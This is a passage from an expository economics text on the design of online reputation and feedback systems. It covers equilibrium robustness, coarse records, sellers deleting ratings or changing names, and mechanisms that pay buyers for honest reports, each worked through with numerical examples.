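The results so far describe the equilibrium that is best for the seller. With one rating on display, bidders offer 2.70 after a positive rating and 1.38 after a negative one, and a seller with a negative rating makes the effort 45% of the time. Dellarocas shows that no trader gains by being the only one to depart from this pattern, but not how traders would arrive at it or why they would keep to it.

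### Agreeing on the good equilibrium

Universal distrust is also an equilibrium, so a marketplace that starts with distrust can stay that way. The seller's business would be worth 31.5 instead of 6 if everyone's expectations changed together, but no trader gains by changing alone.

The efficient equilibrium also requires traders to pass up a better deal after every negative rating. A seller with a negative on display is indifferent between effort and cheating, so he would be willing to make the effort in this one sale if he and the bidders all expected him to. He would then receive 2.70 instead of 1.38, and the winning bidder would be more likely to get a good item.

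Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) exclude equilibria of this kind in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, a study of cooperation among strangers. They call an equilibrium coordination proof if two people who meet never settle on one self-enforcing outcome when another would be better for both. Their game differs from Dellarocas's, but his price cut would fail this test. The equilibrium in which everybody expects cheating would pass, because a seller whose rating has no effect on later prices strictly prefers to cheat.

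### An exact probability that nobody has a reason to choose

An indifferent seller has no reason to make the effort 45% of the time rather than 30% or 60%. But if sellers made the effort at any other frequency, the gap between the two prices would move away from 1.32, and they would either all cheat or all make the effort.

The gap of 1.32 is also right only if the seller's effort costs exactly 1. If it costs him 1.10, he always cheats, and if it costs him 0.90, he never does.

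Buyers must also believe the 45% figure, even when they know the negative was an accident. A one-time buyer cannot check it from her own experience. A marketplace could publish how often a negative follows a negative and how often one follows a positive, but these rates would support the belief only if sellers already behaved that way.

Economists' standard defence of mixed strategies, which comes from John Harsanyi, is that people need not actually randomize. Each person's costs or tastes vary a little in ways that others cannot see, so each makes a definite choice that looks random from outside. An equilibrium is purifiable if it survives adding such small private differences. Many mixed equilibria are purifiable, but Dellarocas's equilibrium with one rating on display is not.

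### How a small private cost removes the punishment

Suppose that effort costs the seller between 0.98 and 1.02, depending on the length of the post office queue, and that only he knows today's cost. Let D again stand for the loss in the value of his business from a negative. He makes the effort if today's cost is at most delta(beta − alpha)D, which is 0.76 × D in the example.

With one rating on display, D is the same for a seller with a positive and a seller with a negative, and so is the highest cost at which each makes the effort. Since the queue does not depend on the record either, both make the effort with the same probability, s. Bidders who understand this offer both the same price. But D is the gap between those two prices, so

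**D = (beta − alpha)w × (s − s) = 0**.

A negative then costs the seller nothing, and he cheats in every sale.

The conclusion holds however little costs vary, even if they only range from 0.9999 to 1.0001. When costs are fixed, the seller is exactly indifferent and can base his choice on the old rating. With any smooth variation in costs, he is almost never indifferent, so the old rating doesn't affect his choice.

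Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, prove a general version for games in which only one player moves at a time and no one, except possibly one long-lived player, can see events beyond some point in the past. In every purifiable equilibrium of such a game, players ignore any part of the past that has no direct effect on present or future payoffs. Under pure moral hazard an old rating has no such effect, so in these equilibria traders repeat the outcome of a single sale forever.

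Their illustration is a chain store that faces a new potential competitor each period. The competitor sees only what happened in the previous period. Suppose competitors stay out unless the store has just tolerated an entrant. A patient store would then fight every entrant to protect its record, so a competitor would have no reason to enter even after seeing the store tolerate one. The threat works only if the store fights half the time, which leaves competitors indifferent about entering, and they happen to enter more often after a tolerated entry. Small private differences in payoffs remove this pattern, and every competitor enters.

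Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, applies the theorem to a game closer to online selling. Each customer places a large or a small order, and the firm then chooses high or low quality. Customers see the firm's last choice without error, but nothing earlier. If they know the firm's costs, the only purifiable outcome is small orders and low quality, which earns the firm 1 per period, whereas large orders and high quality would earn it 2. If there is instead a small chance that the firm is a type that always provides high quality, a purifiable equilibrium worth 2 exists for any discount factor above one half. Customers can then learn something about the firm's type from its last choice, so they have a reason to respond to it. If that chance is at most one in nine, the outcome with small orders and low quality also remains possible.

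### Why buyers let offenders back early

Longer records do not help if buyers can see exactly when each offence happened. Bhaskar and Thomas (2018), in *Community Enforcement of Trust*, show this for a market where lenders and borrowers meet at random, each pair only once. A borrower can default on purpose or through bad luck, and lenders see her behavior for a limited number of past periods. Many real records are limited in this way. In the United States, credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, and Amazon shows a summary of a seller's last twelve months.

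The model also applies when a buyer orders from a seller. In the running example, suppose the price is fixed at 2.40 and a different buyer meets the seller each period and either buys or refuses. A careful seller's item is worth 2.70 on average, so she gains 0.30 by buying from him, but she loses 2.10 by buying from a careless seller. Each negative rating stays on file for two periods, during which buyers are supposed to refuse the seller. Refusing him for only one period would not quite deter cheating, because his expected loss of 0.97 is less than the 1 he saves. Refusing him for two periods does deter it, because his expected loss rises to 1.75.

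Suppose a buyer meets a seller whose negative rating is two periods old. That rating will be gone by the next period whatever he does today, so his next record will show only the rating she gives him. The same is true of a seller with a clean record, so he has the same reason to be careful. The buyer expects an item worth 2.70 at a price of 2.40, and she buys.

All buyers can work this out, so in practice they refuse a seller for only one period. A seller whose negative is one period old is then in the same position, because by the next period buyers will ignore that negative and only today's rating will count. Buyers therefore buy from him too. The same reasoning eliminates an exclusion of any length, and without exclusion, sellers cheat and buyers stop buying. Bhaskar and Thomas conclude that perfect information about a limited past rules out all lending in any equilibrium that survives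 small private differences in payoffs.

### How a coarser record restores trust

The remedy is to show buyers less information. Suppose the platform reveals only whether a seller has had any negative in the last two periods. Flagged sellers then differ in how much exclusion they have left. If a buyer trades with a seller whose negative is one period old, another negative would extend that seller's exclusion by only one period. Avoiding that extra period is worth 0.85 to him, less than the 1 he saves by cheating, so he would cheat. A seller whose negative is two periods old would be careful.

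A buyer cannot tell which of the two positions a flagged seller is in. Both are equally likely, so she expects an item worth 1.50 on average and refuses to pay 2.40. Clean sellers strictly prefer to be careful, and buyers strictly prefer to buy from them and to refuse flagged sellers. Because nobody is indifferent, small private differences in costs or tastes don't change what anyone does.

Bhaskar and Thomas describe the result as adverse selection that the record creates. All the sellers are equally honest and able, but a buyer who approaches a flagged seller risks picking one who currently has little to lose.

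In this example the seller's business is worth 23.6. It would be worth 28 if he could commit to effort at the fixed price, and 25.5 if the punishment were exactly as large as deterrence requires. The value falls short of 25.5 because an exclusion lasts a whole number of periods, and two periods are longer than needed to deter him from shirking. Bhaskar and Thomas show that the flag always allows an equilibrium that gives the borrower, or here the seller, the best attainable payoff apart from the loss due to this rounding.

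Buyers may do less well if a purchase from a careful seller is very profitable, because they will then be tempted even by a group that contains many cheats. In equilibrium, they buy from flagged sellers some of the time. The sellers who cheat them restart their exclusion, so the flagged group fills up with sellers who have little to lose, until buying from the group is no longer profitable. This equilibrium also involves random choices, but small differences in buyers' tastes can produce them. Sellers do as well as before, but buyers' total gains can be low because many sellers have bad records.

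Bhaskar and Thomas find that an odder rule gives both sides the best attainable payoff. The platform flags borrowers with a single default but treats those with several as if they had none. A flagged borrower gains by defaulting again, so lenders have good reason to refuse anyone who is flagged. They concede that such a rule might be unappealing in some settings. A marketplace would have trouble explaining to customers why a second complaint clears a seller's name. A small cost of applying for a loan also makes lenders distrust applicants with bad records, because among borrowers with such records, those who mean to default gain more from a loan and are keener to apply.

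The lenders in this model accept or refuse, while Dellarocas's buyers bid, but hiding the order of ratings can also sustain a price cut. Suppose bidders learn only whether either of the seller's last two ratings was negative. A seller whose latest rating is negative will be flagged at the next sale whatever he does, so he loses less from another negative than a seller whose latest rating is positive. This gives the two sellers a real reason to behave differently.

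In the running example, there is an equilibrium in which sellers always make the effort if their latest rating is positive, and make it about 19% of the time if it is negative. Bidders, who cannot see how long a seller has been trading, offer 2.70 after a positive rating and 1.16 after a negative one. The business of a seller with a clean record is worth 28.6, or 84% of the first best, compared with 93% in Dellarocas's equilibrium. Unlike Dellarocas's, however, this equilibrium is robust to small variations in cost, which can produce the 19% by themselves.

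The theorem also doesn't cover Dellarocas's longer records, in which each new rating replaces a random old one, because a rating can stay on file for any number of sales. When a record shows two or more ratings, sellers with different numbers of negatives can lose slightly different amounts from the next negative. If costs vary only slightly, these differences are enough to make one seller always careful and another often careless. Dellarocas's price cut can therefore persist under at least some kinds of cost variation when the record is longer, but never when it shows a single rating.

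### Who carries out the punishment

A ban enforced by the platform avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what buyers want. Even a buyer who believes a banned seller would now be careful can't buy from him. Every seller still trading has the same standing, so nobody has to behave differently in two situations that look the same to him. Setting the probability of a ban slightly above the minimum also keeps sellers careful on days when effort costs 1.02. Fines and the licence proposed by Jurca and Faltings work for the same reason.

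If buyers have to enforce the ban, they must want to refuse the seller each time they meet him. If the record is detailed and the offence eventually drops off it, they won't, for the reasons Bhaskar and Thomas give. A mark that never expires would work better. If buyers ignore all later ratings of a marked seller, he has no reason to be careful, and they are right to offer only 0.30. But the platform would have to keep the mark forever and stop the seller from returning under another name.

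### When sellers can edit their records

All these punishments depend on a negative staying on the record until the rules remove it. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies large populations in which players meet at random and can delete ratings from their own records or add ratings to them. The main result is that players who stay in the market long enough almost never cooperate if they can delete ratings, or if they can add ratings and the ratings are noisy.

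A seller who can delete today's rating can always keep the record he already has, so the value of his business never falls. Threats therefore don't work, and only the reward of a better record can make him careful. In the running example, each careful sale must raise the value of his business by at least 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The business is worth at least 6, which he gets by always cheating, and at most 54, which he would get by selling at 2.70 forever without making any effort. He can therefore be careful in no more than about 46 sales on average, however long he trades.

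This limit matters little to a seller who expects to make 20 sales. If he expects to make 10,000 and has the same delta of 0.95 because he is impatient, he is careful less than 1% of the time. Unlike in most models of repeated sales, it matters here whether delta is below 1 because sellers leave or because they are impatient, because a market of long-lived sellers fills up with those who have already earned the best record and have nothing left to gain. Pei also considers a platform that wipes some records at random to return sellers to an earlier stage, and finds that this cannot bring about full cooperation.

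Pei's main examples are prisoner's dilemmas, in which both sides can cheat, but the theorem about long-lived players needs only one side to have an action that is always better in a single meeting, as a seller who gains by cheating does. The working version, Pei (2024), mentions restaurants that bribe customers to delete bad reviews on Yelp and applies the results to a game of orders and quality like Sperisen's. If customers gain more from a large order when quality is high, sellers who can delete ratings never supply high quality in a purifiable equilibrium, whatever their lifespan.

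Both results depend on sellers being able to delete ratings cheaply. A small bribe doesn't change Pei's conclusion, but a large one would act like a fine. Platforms that make reviews hard to remove therefore protect sellers' incentive to be careful, as well as informing later buyers.

### When both sides can cheat

Fudenberg and Wolitzky mainly ask how much accidents reduce cooperation when strangers meet at random. Both partners can cheat. A joint project succeeds with probability p if both cooperate and always fails otherwise, and everyone sees a partner's past successes and failures. In the best coordination-proof equilibrium, a lottery after each failure decides whether a cooperator becomes a permanent defector, much like the lottery ban. Cooperators refuse to cooperate with defectors, so their joint projects fail and the cooperators may become defectors too, even if they had nothing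 to do with the original accident.

The damage can be large. Suppose p is 0.9 and cheating a cooperative partner yields 20% more than cooperating. Fudenberg and Wolitzky's formulas imply that the population gets about 94% of the payoff from constant cooperation, while two people who always deal with each other get about 98%. If cheating yields 50% more, the figures fall to about 69% and 94%, and at 55% more, strangers can't cooperate at all.

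If people can refuse to deal with a defector without it counting as a failure, accidents no longer spread. In the 50% case, the strangers' figure rises from 69% to about 89%. One-sided moral hazard has a similar advantage, because a buyer who pays in advance can't cheat and has no record to damage, so punishing one seller doesn't spoil anyone else's record. Fudenberg and Wolitzky note that cooperation in Bhaskar and Thomas's market can be as efficient as in a fixed partnership.

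### What a platform can recommend

Jurca argues that when there are multiple equilibria, the platform can recommend one. Traders on a large site already read its rules and advice, and once they expect one another to follow the recommended equilibrium, none of them gains by doing something else. This is a convincing answer to the worry that a marketplace might get stuck in mutual distrust. Strangers could hardly agree among themselves on what a negative rating should lead to, but a platform can tell all of them at once.

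The price cut based on one rating isn't robust even if the platform recommends how to play. The platform would have to advise sellers with a negative rating to cheat 55% of the time, and no marketplace would publish that advice. Even a seller who wanted to comply would do better to ignore it and decide based on today's cost.

Jurca's arrangements in which the seller's action is certain in every state do better here. The platform tracks the state, and the consequences of a rating depend on it, so a seller has a reason to act differently in each state. But the five-state version for the CD seller has almost no slack, so a small rise in the price of new discs would tempt him to send second-hand ones.

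A recommendation works best with a ban set slightly above the minimum, or with a fee or licence. The platform can then tell every seller to send the item as described and every buyer to bid accordingly. With a large enough licence, sellers would follow this advice even before buyers trusted them, whereas a ban works only if buyers believe the advice from the start.

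## What happens when ratings are missing or mistaken, or sellers change names?

The results so far assume that every buyer leaves a rating, that no rating is mistaken, and that the seller never changes names. Dellarocas relaxes these assumptions one at a time. Buyers still have no motive to deceive, so wrong ratings are honest mistakes.

### Buyers who click the wrong button

Suppose one buyer in twenty, at random, gives the opposite of the rating she intended. In the running example, a careful seller then gets a negative in 14% of sales instead of 10%. Buyers of bad items leave 9.5 negatives per hundred sales, and satisfied buyers leave another 4.5 by mistake. For a careless seller, the chance of a negative falls from 90% to 86%.

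Mistaken ratings don't change the quality of the goods, so bidders offer as much as before for a given level of effort. But cheating now raises the chance of a negative by 0.72 instead of 0.80, so each negative must cost the seller 1.46 instead of 1.32. Honest sellers also get more negatives. Their average loss per sale rises from 0.125 to 0.14/0.72, or about 0.194, and a business with a clean record is worth 30.1 instead of 31.5. Because the price must fall further after a negative, the w/c needed with one rating on display rises from about 1.64 to about 1.83. Dellarocas adds that publishing the whole history of ratings would recover none of the loss.

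Almost all the damage comes from satisfied buyers who leave a negative by mistake. The loss per sale would be 0.191 if only satisfied buyers made mistakes, but it would stay at 0.125 if only dissatisfied buyers did, because the chance of a negative would fall by the same 5% for careful and careless sellers. Each negative would then have to cost slightly more, but honest sellers would get slightly fewer.

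Slips matter most when goods seldom fail. With the values Dellarocas suggests for eBay (alpha = 0.01, beta = 0.99), a 5% slip rate raises the average loss from about 1% of c to nearly 7%, because a careful seller then gets about five mistaken negatives for every deserved one. Asking buyers to confirm a negative before the site publishes it would probably be an easy improvement.

### Buyers who say nothing

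When a buyer leaves no rating, a marketplace can count her silence as positive, count it as negative, or leave the seller's record unchanged. Dellarocas assumes that a fixed share of buyers stay silent and concludes that counting silence as positive is best.

Suppose half of dissatisfied buyers stay silent, and the marketplace counts their silence as positive. The chance of a negative then halves, to 0.05 after high effort and 0.45 after low effort. Each negative must now cost the seller 2.63, twice as much as before, but an honest seller gets half as many. He still loses 0.125 per sale on average, so his business can still be worth at most 31.5. The number of satisfied buyers who stay silent doesn't matter, because the marketplace records a positive either way.

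Counting a missing rating as negative punishes sellers when satisfied buyers don't bother to leave one. If half of satisfied buyers leave no rating, a careful seller gets a negative 55% of the time, and deterring him from cheating costs him an average of 1.375 per sale out of a profit of 1.70. This policy matches the first only if every satisfied buyer leaves a rating.

Ignoring missing ratings works as well as counting them as positive when satisfied and dissatisfied buyers are equally likely to rate. Otherwise it works worse. A seller displaying a positive rating takes care in order to avoid a negative, which only dissatisfied buyers leave, while a seller displaying a negative takes care in order to earn a positive, which only satisfied buyers leave, so the price gap between them cannot be exactly right for both.

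This ranking depends on the margin being high enough. Counting silence as positive divides the required w/c by the share of dissatisfied buyers who report. If half of them report, the requirement with one rating on display rises from 1.64 to 3.29, which is more than the running example's 3. Even if buyers paid full price after a positive and expected no effort after a negative, the price gap would be only 2.40, less than the necessary 2.63. The seller therefore always cheats, and his business is worth 6. At least 55% of dissatisfied buyers would have to report for the price cut to deter cheating.

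Solving the one-rating case for each policy gives the following values for a seller who starts with a clean record.

| Who leaves a rating | Silence counts as positive | Silence counts as negative | Silence ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dissatisfied buyers, half of satisfied ones | 31.5 | 6 | 29.0 |
| 60% of dissatisfied buyers, all satisfied ones | 31.5 | 31.5 | 6 |
| Half of each | 6 | 6 | 31.5 |

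The last row differs from Dellarocas's ranking because his proof compares the policies only where the margin is high enough for the first one to work. When the marketplace ignores silence, a negative stays on display until a buyer leaves a new rating, which takes two sales on average if half of buyers leave ratings. The seller's loss of 2.63 is spread over those sales, so a price cut of 1.38 per sale is enough.

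eBay ignored unrated sales, and Dellarocas advised it to count them as positive after a set period. The advice looks doubtful for goods with thin margins. He illustrates the eBay case with thirty ratings on display, a delta of 0.999 and half of all buyers silent. Counting silence as positive then requires a w/c of about 2.15, but the same equations give only about 1.10 if the marketplace ignores silence. The change would help where margins are high and satisfied and dissatisfied buyers report at different rates.

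A platform that bans sellers by lottery can count missing ratings as positive, even in the running example. It only has to double the chance of a ban after each reported negative, from 4.2% to 8.4%.

### Sellers who start again

Many sites let a seller abandon an account and open another at almost no cost. If newcomers start with a clean record, a seller who gets a negative will return at once under a new name. He loses no future profit from the negative, so he cheats in every sale. Buyers foresee this and offer everyone 0.30, so the business is worth 6 instead of 31.5. A higher margin does not help, because the seller never has to give up any of it.

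Dellarocas proposes giving newcomers the worst record the system allows, so that nobody can improve his record by changing his name. When the system displays one rating, a newcomer starts with an unearned negative. Bidders offer him 1.38 for his first item, and his business is worth about 30.2, 1.32 less than if he could start with a clean record.

The remedy lowers the value of the business more when the record is longer, because each starting negative takes off another 1.32. A newcomer who starts with ten negatives out of ten has a business worth only 18.3. The length of the record doesn't affect the best payoff when sellers keep their names, but once they can change names, a single rating is strictly better.

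Dellarocas also proves that a newcomer's business can be worth at most 30.2 in any marketplace that publishes all or some past ratings. A seller will abandon any record worth less than a newcomer's, so a newcomer's business can be worth no more than one that has just received a negative rating. To deter cheating, a business must be worth at least 1.32 less after a negative rating than after a positive one, and after a positive one it is worth at most 31.5.

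A frequent seller loses little from this. It takes about 4% off the value of the business when delta is 0.95 and less than 1% when delta is 0.99, but 20% when delta is 0.8. The remedy also relies on the one-rating price cut, which disappears if the cost of effort varies even slightly in ways that buyers can't see.

### Paying one's dues

Dellarocas's rule resembles an earlier result by Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They study a large group whose members meet in random pairs each period. If both partners cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. Each period a fixed share of members leaves, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see each name's past actions, but anyone can take a new name for free.

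If members had to keep their names, they could cooperate almost all the time by cheating only those who had broken the rules in the previous period. When members can change names freely, offenders escape this punishment by returning as newcomers. The group could instead threaten that everybody will stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats. This would work if nobody made mistakes, but a single mistake or vandal would end cooperation permanently. A temporary shutdown does no better in a large group, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

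Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members who are allowed to cheat them. A member who cheats when it isn't allowed has to take a new name and start over as a newcomer. The dues need not apply in every period. If a tenth of members leave each period, it is enough to require dues about 58% of the time, with a public random signal determining when.

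In that case, the group gets about 95% of the payoff from full cooperation if it is large and slips are rare. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better, so some mistreatment of newcomers is unavoidable as long as names are free. The same holds in Dellarocas's market, but there the dues benefit nobody. When an established member cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the member gains 1, so half of the loss is transferred to the member. When a buyer pays a new seller less, she also gets a less reliable item, so the whole 1.32 is wasted.

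A registration fee would avoid the waste because the marketplace collects the money, as it does with a fee for returning after a ban. Friedman and Resnick object that people value money differently. If a wealthy member cares a hundredth as much about a given sum as a poor one does, a fee large enough to keep the wealthy member honest will exclude the poor one.

They prefer a name that each person can obtain only once. A trusted intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies one name per person for a given site or group of sites. An encryption technique called a blind signature lets it do this without learning which name it certified. Members then distrust anybody without a certificate, and certified newcomers can start with a clean record. In Dellarocas's market, this would restore the full 31.5. The intermediary must still decide how widely each name applies. A name that covers many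 sites makes people more accountable but also links activities they may want to keep apart.

Low payoffs early in a relationship can deter cheating even when nobody can see anyone's past. In *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) study pairs who play together until one of them leaves for a new partner who doesn't know their history. In one of their examples, each partner earns 1 in the first round, 2 in the second and 8 in every later round. A player who cheats in the second round gets 11, but his partner leaves and he has to start again. Repeating this earns him an average of 6 per round, so a patient player prefers to stay and earn 8. Fleischmann and colleagues call the low-paying early rounds "hazing" and prove that finding the version that sacrifices the least payoff is NP-hard in general. In some games, that version requires one player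 to give up more than the other, even when both have the same options.

### The cost to honest newcomers

The theory requires buyers to treat newcomers as badly as sellers with the worst record. *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) tested this in a laboratory. In each of twenty rounds, a buyer could send a seller up to 10 units. The experimenter tripled the amount, the seller decided how much to return, and the buyer rated the seller. In one version, sellers could erase their ratings and appear as new. Genuine newcomers also joined over time, and buyers could not tell them from sellers who had erased their ratings.

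When sellers could erase their ratings, buyers sent 6.0 units on average instead of 7.0, and their average return was 36% instead of 61%. Buyers were wary of newcomers but still sent them 4.9 units, compared with 3.3 for a seller with one more negative rating than positive. A seller in that position therefore gained by starting again, and 86% did. Genuine newcomers received about 1.8 units less than they did when buyers knew they were new. Buyers' distrust thus hurt these newcomers but was too weak to protect buyers from sellers who changed names. Sellers who cheated and changed names earned more than those who shared fairly.

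The dues may also have to grow with the business. Dellarocas's seller has one item at stake in each period, so dues of 1.32 are enough. In *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), a better and longer record attracts more business, so the seller has more to lose by cheating but can also gain more from it. If a good record brought the seller in the running example ten orders at once, he could save 10 by filling none of them and then return under a new name. To deter him, the new name would have to be worth at least 10.5 less than the old one. The paper is about software agents that trade on blockchains, where new identities cost little, but its model fits any market where sellers can replace their names. Gatta and colleagues add a deposit that the seller forfeits if he cheats, but note that a larger deposit also makes honest trading more expensive, which can reduce an honest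 seller's effort.

When sellers differ in quality, low starting prices can also attract the low-quality ones. In the model of *Harvesting Ratings*, low-quality entrants use low prices to collect good ratings. Positive ratings then become more common and less informative, which discourages high-quality sellers from entering. Making it easier to leave a rating has a similar effect, which is a reason for caution about simplifying the form to get more buyers to rate. The paper suggests discouraging excessive discounts by new sellers and displaying the price paid alongside the rating.

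In *Ratings design and barriers to entry*, Vellodi studies how established firms' long records can make entry harder for newcomers. In a model where nobody knows a firm's quality at first, suppressing reviews of highly rated firms increases entry and makes consumers better off. Dellarocas's single displayed rating also hides an established seller's long record, without making buyers worse off under pure moral hazard.

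## What happens when buyers have reasons to lie?

Some buyers want to mislead, unlike those who press the wrong button or never leave a rating. Because a one-time buyer gains nothing by telling the truth, even a weak motive to lie can determine what she reports.

### Motives to misreport

The mildest motive is saving effort. A buyer has to log in and fill out a form that helps only later buyers, so economic theory predicts too few ratings, as Witkowski (2012) notes in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*.

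A repeat customer may be tempted to leave a false negative because it lowers the seller's price. In Dellarocas's equilibrium this would not benefit her, because the seller takes less care while a negative is on display and the lower price only reflects the lower expected quality. She can gain if something else keeps the seller careful, such as his wish to keep her as a customer. Leaving a true positive can also hurt a repeat buyer, since a good supplier may become too busy to serve her.

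Fear of retaliation can keep a buyer from complaining. eBay used to let sellers rate buyers freely. Witkowski cites evidence that before 2008 sellers waited for the buyer's rating and then copied it, so a buyer who left a negative rating usually got one back.

Rival sellers may leave fake negative ratings or pay buyers to leave them, and a seller may pay for positive ones. In the running example, replacing a negative rating with a positive one is worth 1.25 to the seller, who can probably buy a positive for much less. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, points out that a disappointed buyer has already lost her money, so a gift card or the threat of a defamation suit may be enough to make her delete a review. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of Amazon, tracks products whose sellers buy fake reviews. Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, lists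 fake reviews, rebates for reviews and reciprocity among the main sources of bias in the empirical literature.

### Paying buyers whose reports agree

A platform could pay buyers for honest reports if it could check them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) propose in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* that each report be checked against another buyer's. Jurca and Faltings (2014) give an example in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*. Alice hires a plumber, Bob, from a directory in which 80% of plumbers are good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of clients and bad ones 15%. If Bob does good work, Alice concludes that he is probably a good plumber and that his next client has an 87% chance of being satisfied. If he does bad work, she puts that chance at 39%.

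The platform pays Alice $1.54 if she and another client both report good work, $2.62 if both report bad work, and nothing if they disagree. If the other client is honest, Alice expects the following payments.

| What Alice sees | If she reports good work | If she reports bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

In either case, she earns a dollar more by reporting honestly. The two payments differ because a flat reward for agreement can fail when bad experiences are rare. A buyer who has trouble with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so she would report a good experience to match. Paying more for the rarer report corrects this.

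Honest reporting is an equilibrium here and earns clients about $1.41 each on average, but they would earn $2.62 each if they all agreed to report bad work. Jurca and Faltings respond by comparing each report with at least four others and paying most when all but one of them match. Even good products fail occasionally, so honest reports will often include one exception, while identical reports from colluders will not.

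### Why the payments fail when the seller chooses

These payments work because Bob is equally skilled with every client. Miller and colleagues warn in a footnote that a seller who deliberately varies his service could break the link between one buyer's report and the next.

Jurca and Faltings give an example in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Binary Reputation Mechanisms* where rewarding a buyer for matching the next buyer's rating encourages her to lie. A seller works hard to build an excellent record and then cheats one buyer. The cheated buyer expects him to treat the next buyer well, so she can expect to earn more by leaving a false positive rating.

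Jurca and Faltings, in *“CONFESS”. Eliciting Honest Feedback without Independent Verification Authorities*, prove this in general. If a seller cheats a single one-time buyer and treats everybody else well, only that buyer can tell him apart from a seller who treats everybody well. Nobody else's report can confirm or contradict hers, so the seller can buy a false positive report from her with the smallest bribe. The proof extends to buyers who return a known number of times, because the last purchase is like a single purchase and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier one.

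Witkowski tries to make honest reporting worthwhile by pairing buyers. The seller serves both before either rating appears, and the platform pays each buyer based on both reports. Payments can make honesty strictly better than lying only if a buyer's own experience changes what she expects the other buyer to report. So no payment scheme works if buyers are sure that the seller is strategic and know how often he makes the effort, or if they are sure that he always makes it.

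Witkowski proves that suitable payments exist whenever buyers believe the probability that the seller is unconditionally honest is strictly between 0 and 1. A buyer who receives a good item then thinks the seller is a little more likely to be honest, and so the other buyer is a little more likely to receive a good item too.

Any such belief is enough in principle, but the payments grow as the share of sellers believed to always make the effort shrinks. Suppose buyers think that one seller in ten always makes the effort and that the others make it 45% of the time. The chance that the other buyer's item is good is then 54% if a buyer's own item was good and 47% if it was bad. Because these chances are so close, a platform has to pay at least 4.80 per rating on average to outweigh a bribe of 1.25, for an item that sells for about 1.50. If buyers think that only one seller in a hundred always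 makes the effort, the payment rises to about 41. The scheme is affordable only when buyers have little to gain from lying. If they think one seller in ten always makes the effort, overcoming a motive worth 0.05 would cost about 0.19 per rating.

Witkowski also cites a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that a strategic seller's occasional cheating eventually reveals that he is strategic. As buyers become surer of this, the payments needed to keep them honest rise further.

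### Holding the buyer's money

Witkowski, Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *Incentive-Compatible Escrow Mechanisms*, drop published ratings. An intermediary holds the buyer's payment and passes it to the seller only if she reports a good item. If she reports a bad one, he gets nothing, and she gets a refund only if another buyer matched with her also reports a bad item.

In the running example, bidders who expect effort offer the full 3, because the one-in-ten chance of a refund offsets the one-in-ten chance of a bad item. The seller earns 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.70 with effort and 0.30 without it, so he makes the effort and earns the first best, even if he never sells again.

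A buyer's report doesn't affect what she pays, so she has no reason to lie about the seller. But she also has no reason to refuse a bribe, and a seller who posted nothing could offer her up to 3 to say the item was good. Peer-comparison payments give her a strict reason to be honest, but again only if sellers differ, this time in how accurately they describe their goods.

A seller could also sell to an accomplice, who would report a good item and have a 10% chance of a refund. This would earn the pair an average of 0.30 per sale before fees, so the marketplace needs a fee above 10% of the price to make it unprofitable. The 9% that eBay charged at the time would be enough if only 1% of items disappointed buyers, but not in the running example.

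### Letting the seller admit failure first

Jurca and Faltings's mechanism relies on repeat customers. In the first version, from 2004, a hotel that admits giving bad service receives a negative rating. In the 2007 version, a seller who admits failure can refund the price and avoid any penalty, since failures also happen by accident.

Their main example is a pizzeria that delivers for a price of 1. A hot pizza is worth 2 to the customer and a late one is worth nothing. Sending a courier at once costs 0.8 and gets the pizza there on time 99% of the time, so c is 0.8 and alpha is 0.01. Without that effort the pizza is always late, so beta is 1. The customer can also eat at a restaurant, which always serves a hot pizza but charges 1.2. Each order goes as follows:

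1. The customer pays the pizzeria 1, or goes to the restaurant.
2. The pizzeria sends the courier at once, or saves the 0.8.
3. The courier and the customer both see whether the pizza is late. If it is, the pizzeria can admit this and refund her, and the platform records a neutral rating that harms nobody.
4. If the pizzeria does not refund her, she rates it. A negative damages the pizzeria's reputation and costs her a fine of 0.01.

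A negative rating contradicts the pizzeria's claim that it delivered on time, so either the buyer or the pizzeria must be lying. The platform can't tell which, so it penalises both.

The mechanism fails if the customer orders only once. She would leave a positive rating to avoid the fine, so the pizzeria would save the 0.8, and she would go to the restaurant instead. A regular customer can threaten to stop ordering. In the equilibrium that Jurca and Faltings propose, the pizzeria always makes the effort and always refunds late orders. If it ever keeps the money for a late pizza, she never orders again.

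The pizzeria earns 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19 per order on average. Its strongest temptation comes when a courier has been delayed by accident, because the effort is already spent and a refund would cost it the full price. Refusing a refund gains 1 and loses a customer who is worth 0.19 on every later order, so refunding is at least as profitable when

delta × 0.19/(1 − delta) ≥ 1,

which means that delta must be at least 1/1.19, or about **0.84**. Here delta is the weight that the pizzeria puts on this customer's next order. If its discount factor is 0.996 per day, she has to order at least once every six weeks.

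In this equilibrium, the customer gains 0.99 per order and the pizzeria gains 0.19, which together make up all the value that home delivery can create. A refund moves money between long-term partners, like an invoice discount between dealers who trade every week.

The pizzeria provides good quality because the customer would otherwise leave, and the threshold would still be 0.84 even if negative ratings didn't affect its reputation. The mechanism produces an accurate record for other people, but this customer doesn't need it.

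### Regular customers who tolerate bad service

The honest equilibrium is only one of many. Jurca and Faltings study the Pareto-optimal ones, in which neither side could do better in another equilibrium without the other doing worse. They prove that customers never leave a negative rating in these equilibria. Both sides know the pizza was late, so what they do next can depend on that directly. A negative rating would only cost the customer the fine, and both sides would do at least as well if she left a positive one and nothing else changed.

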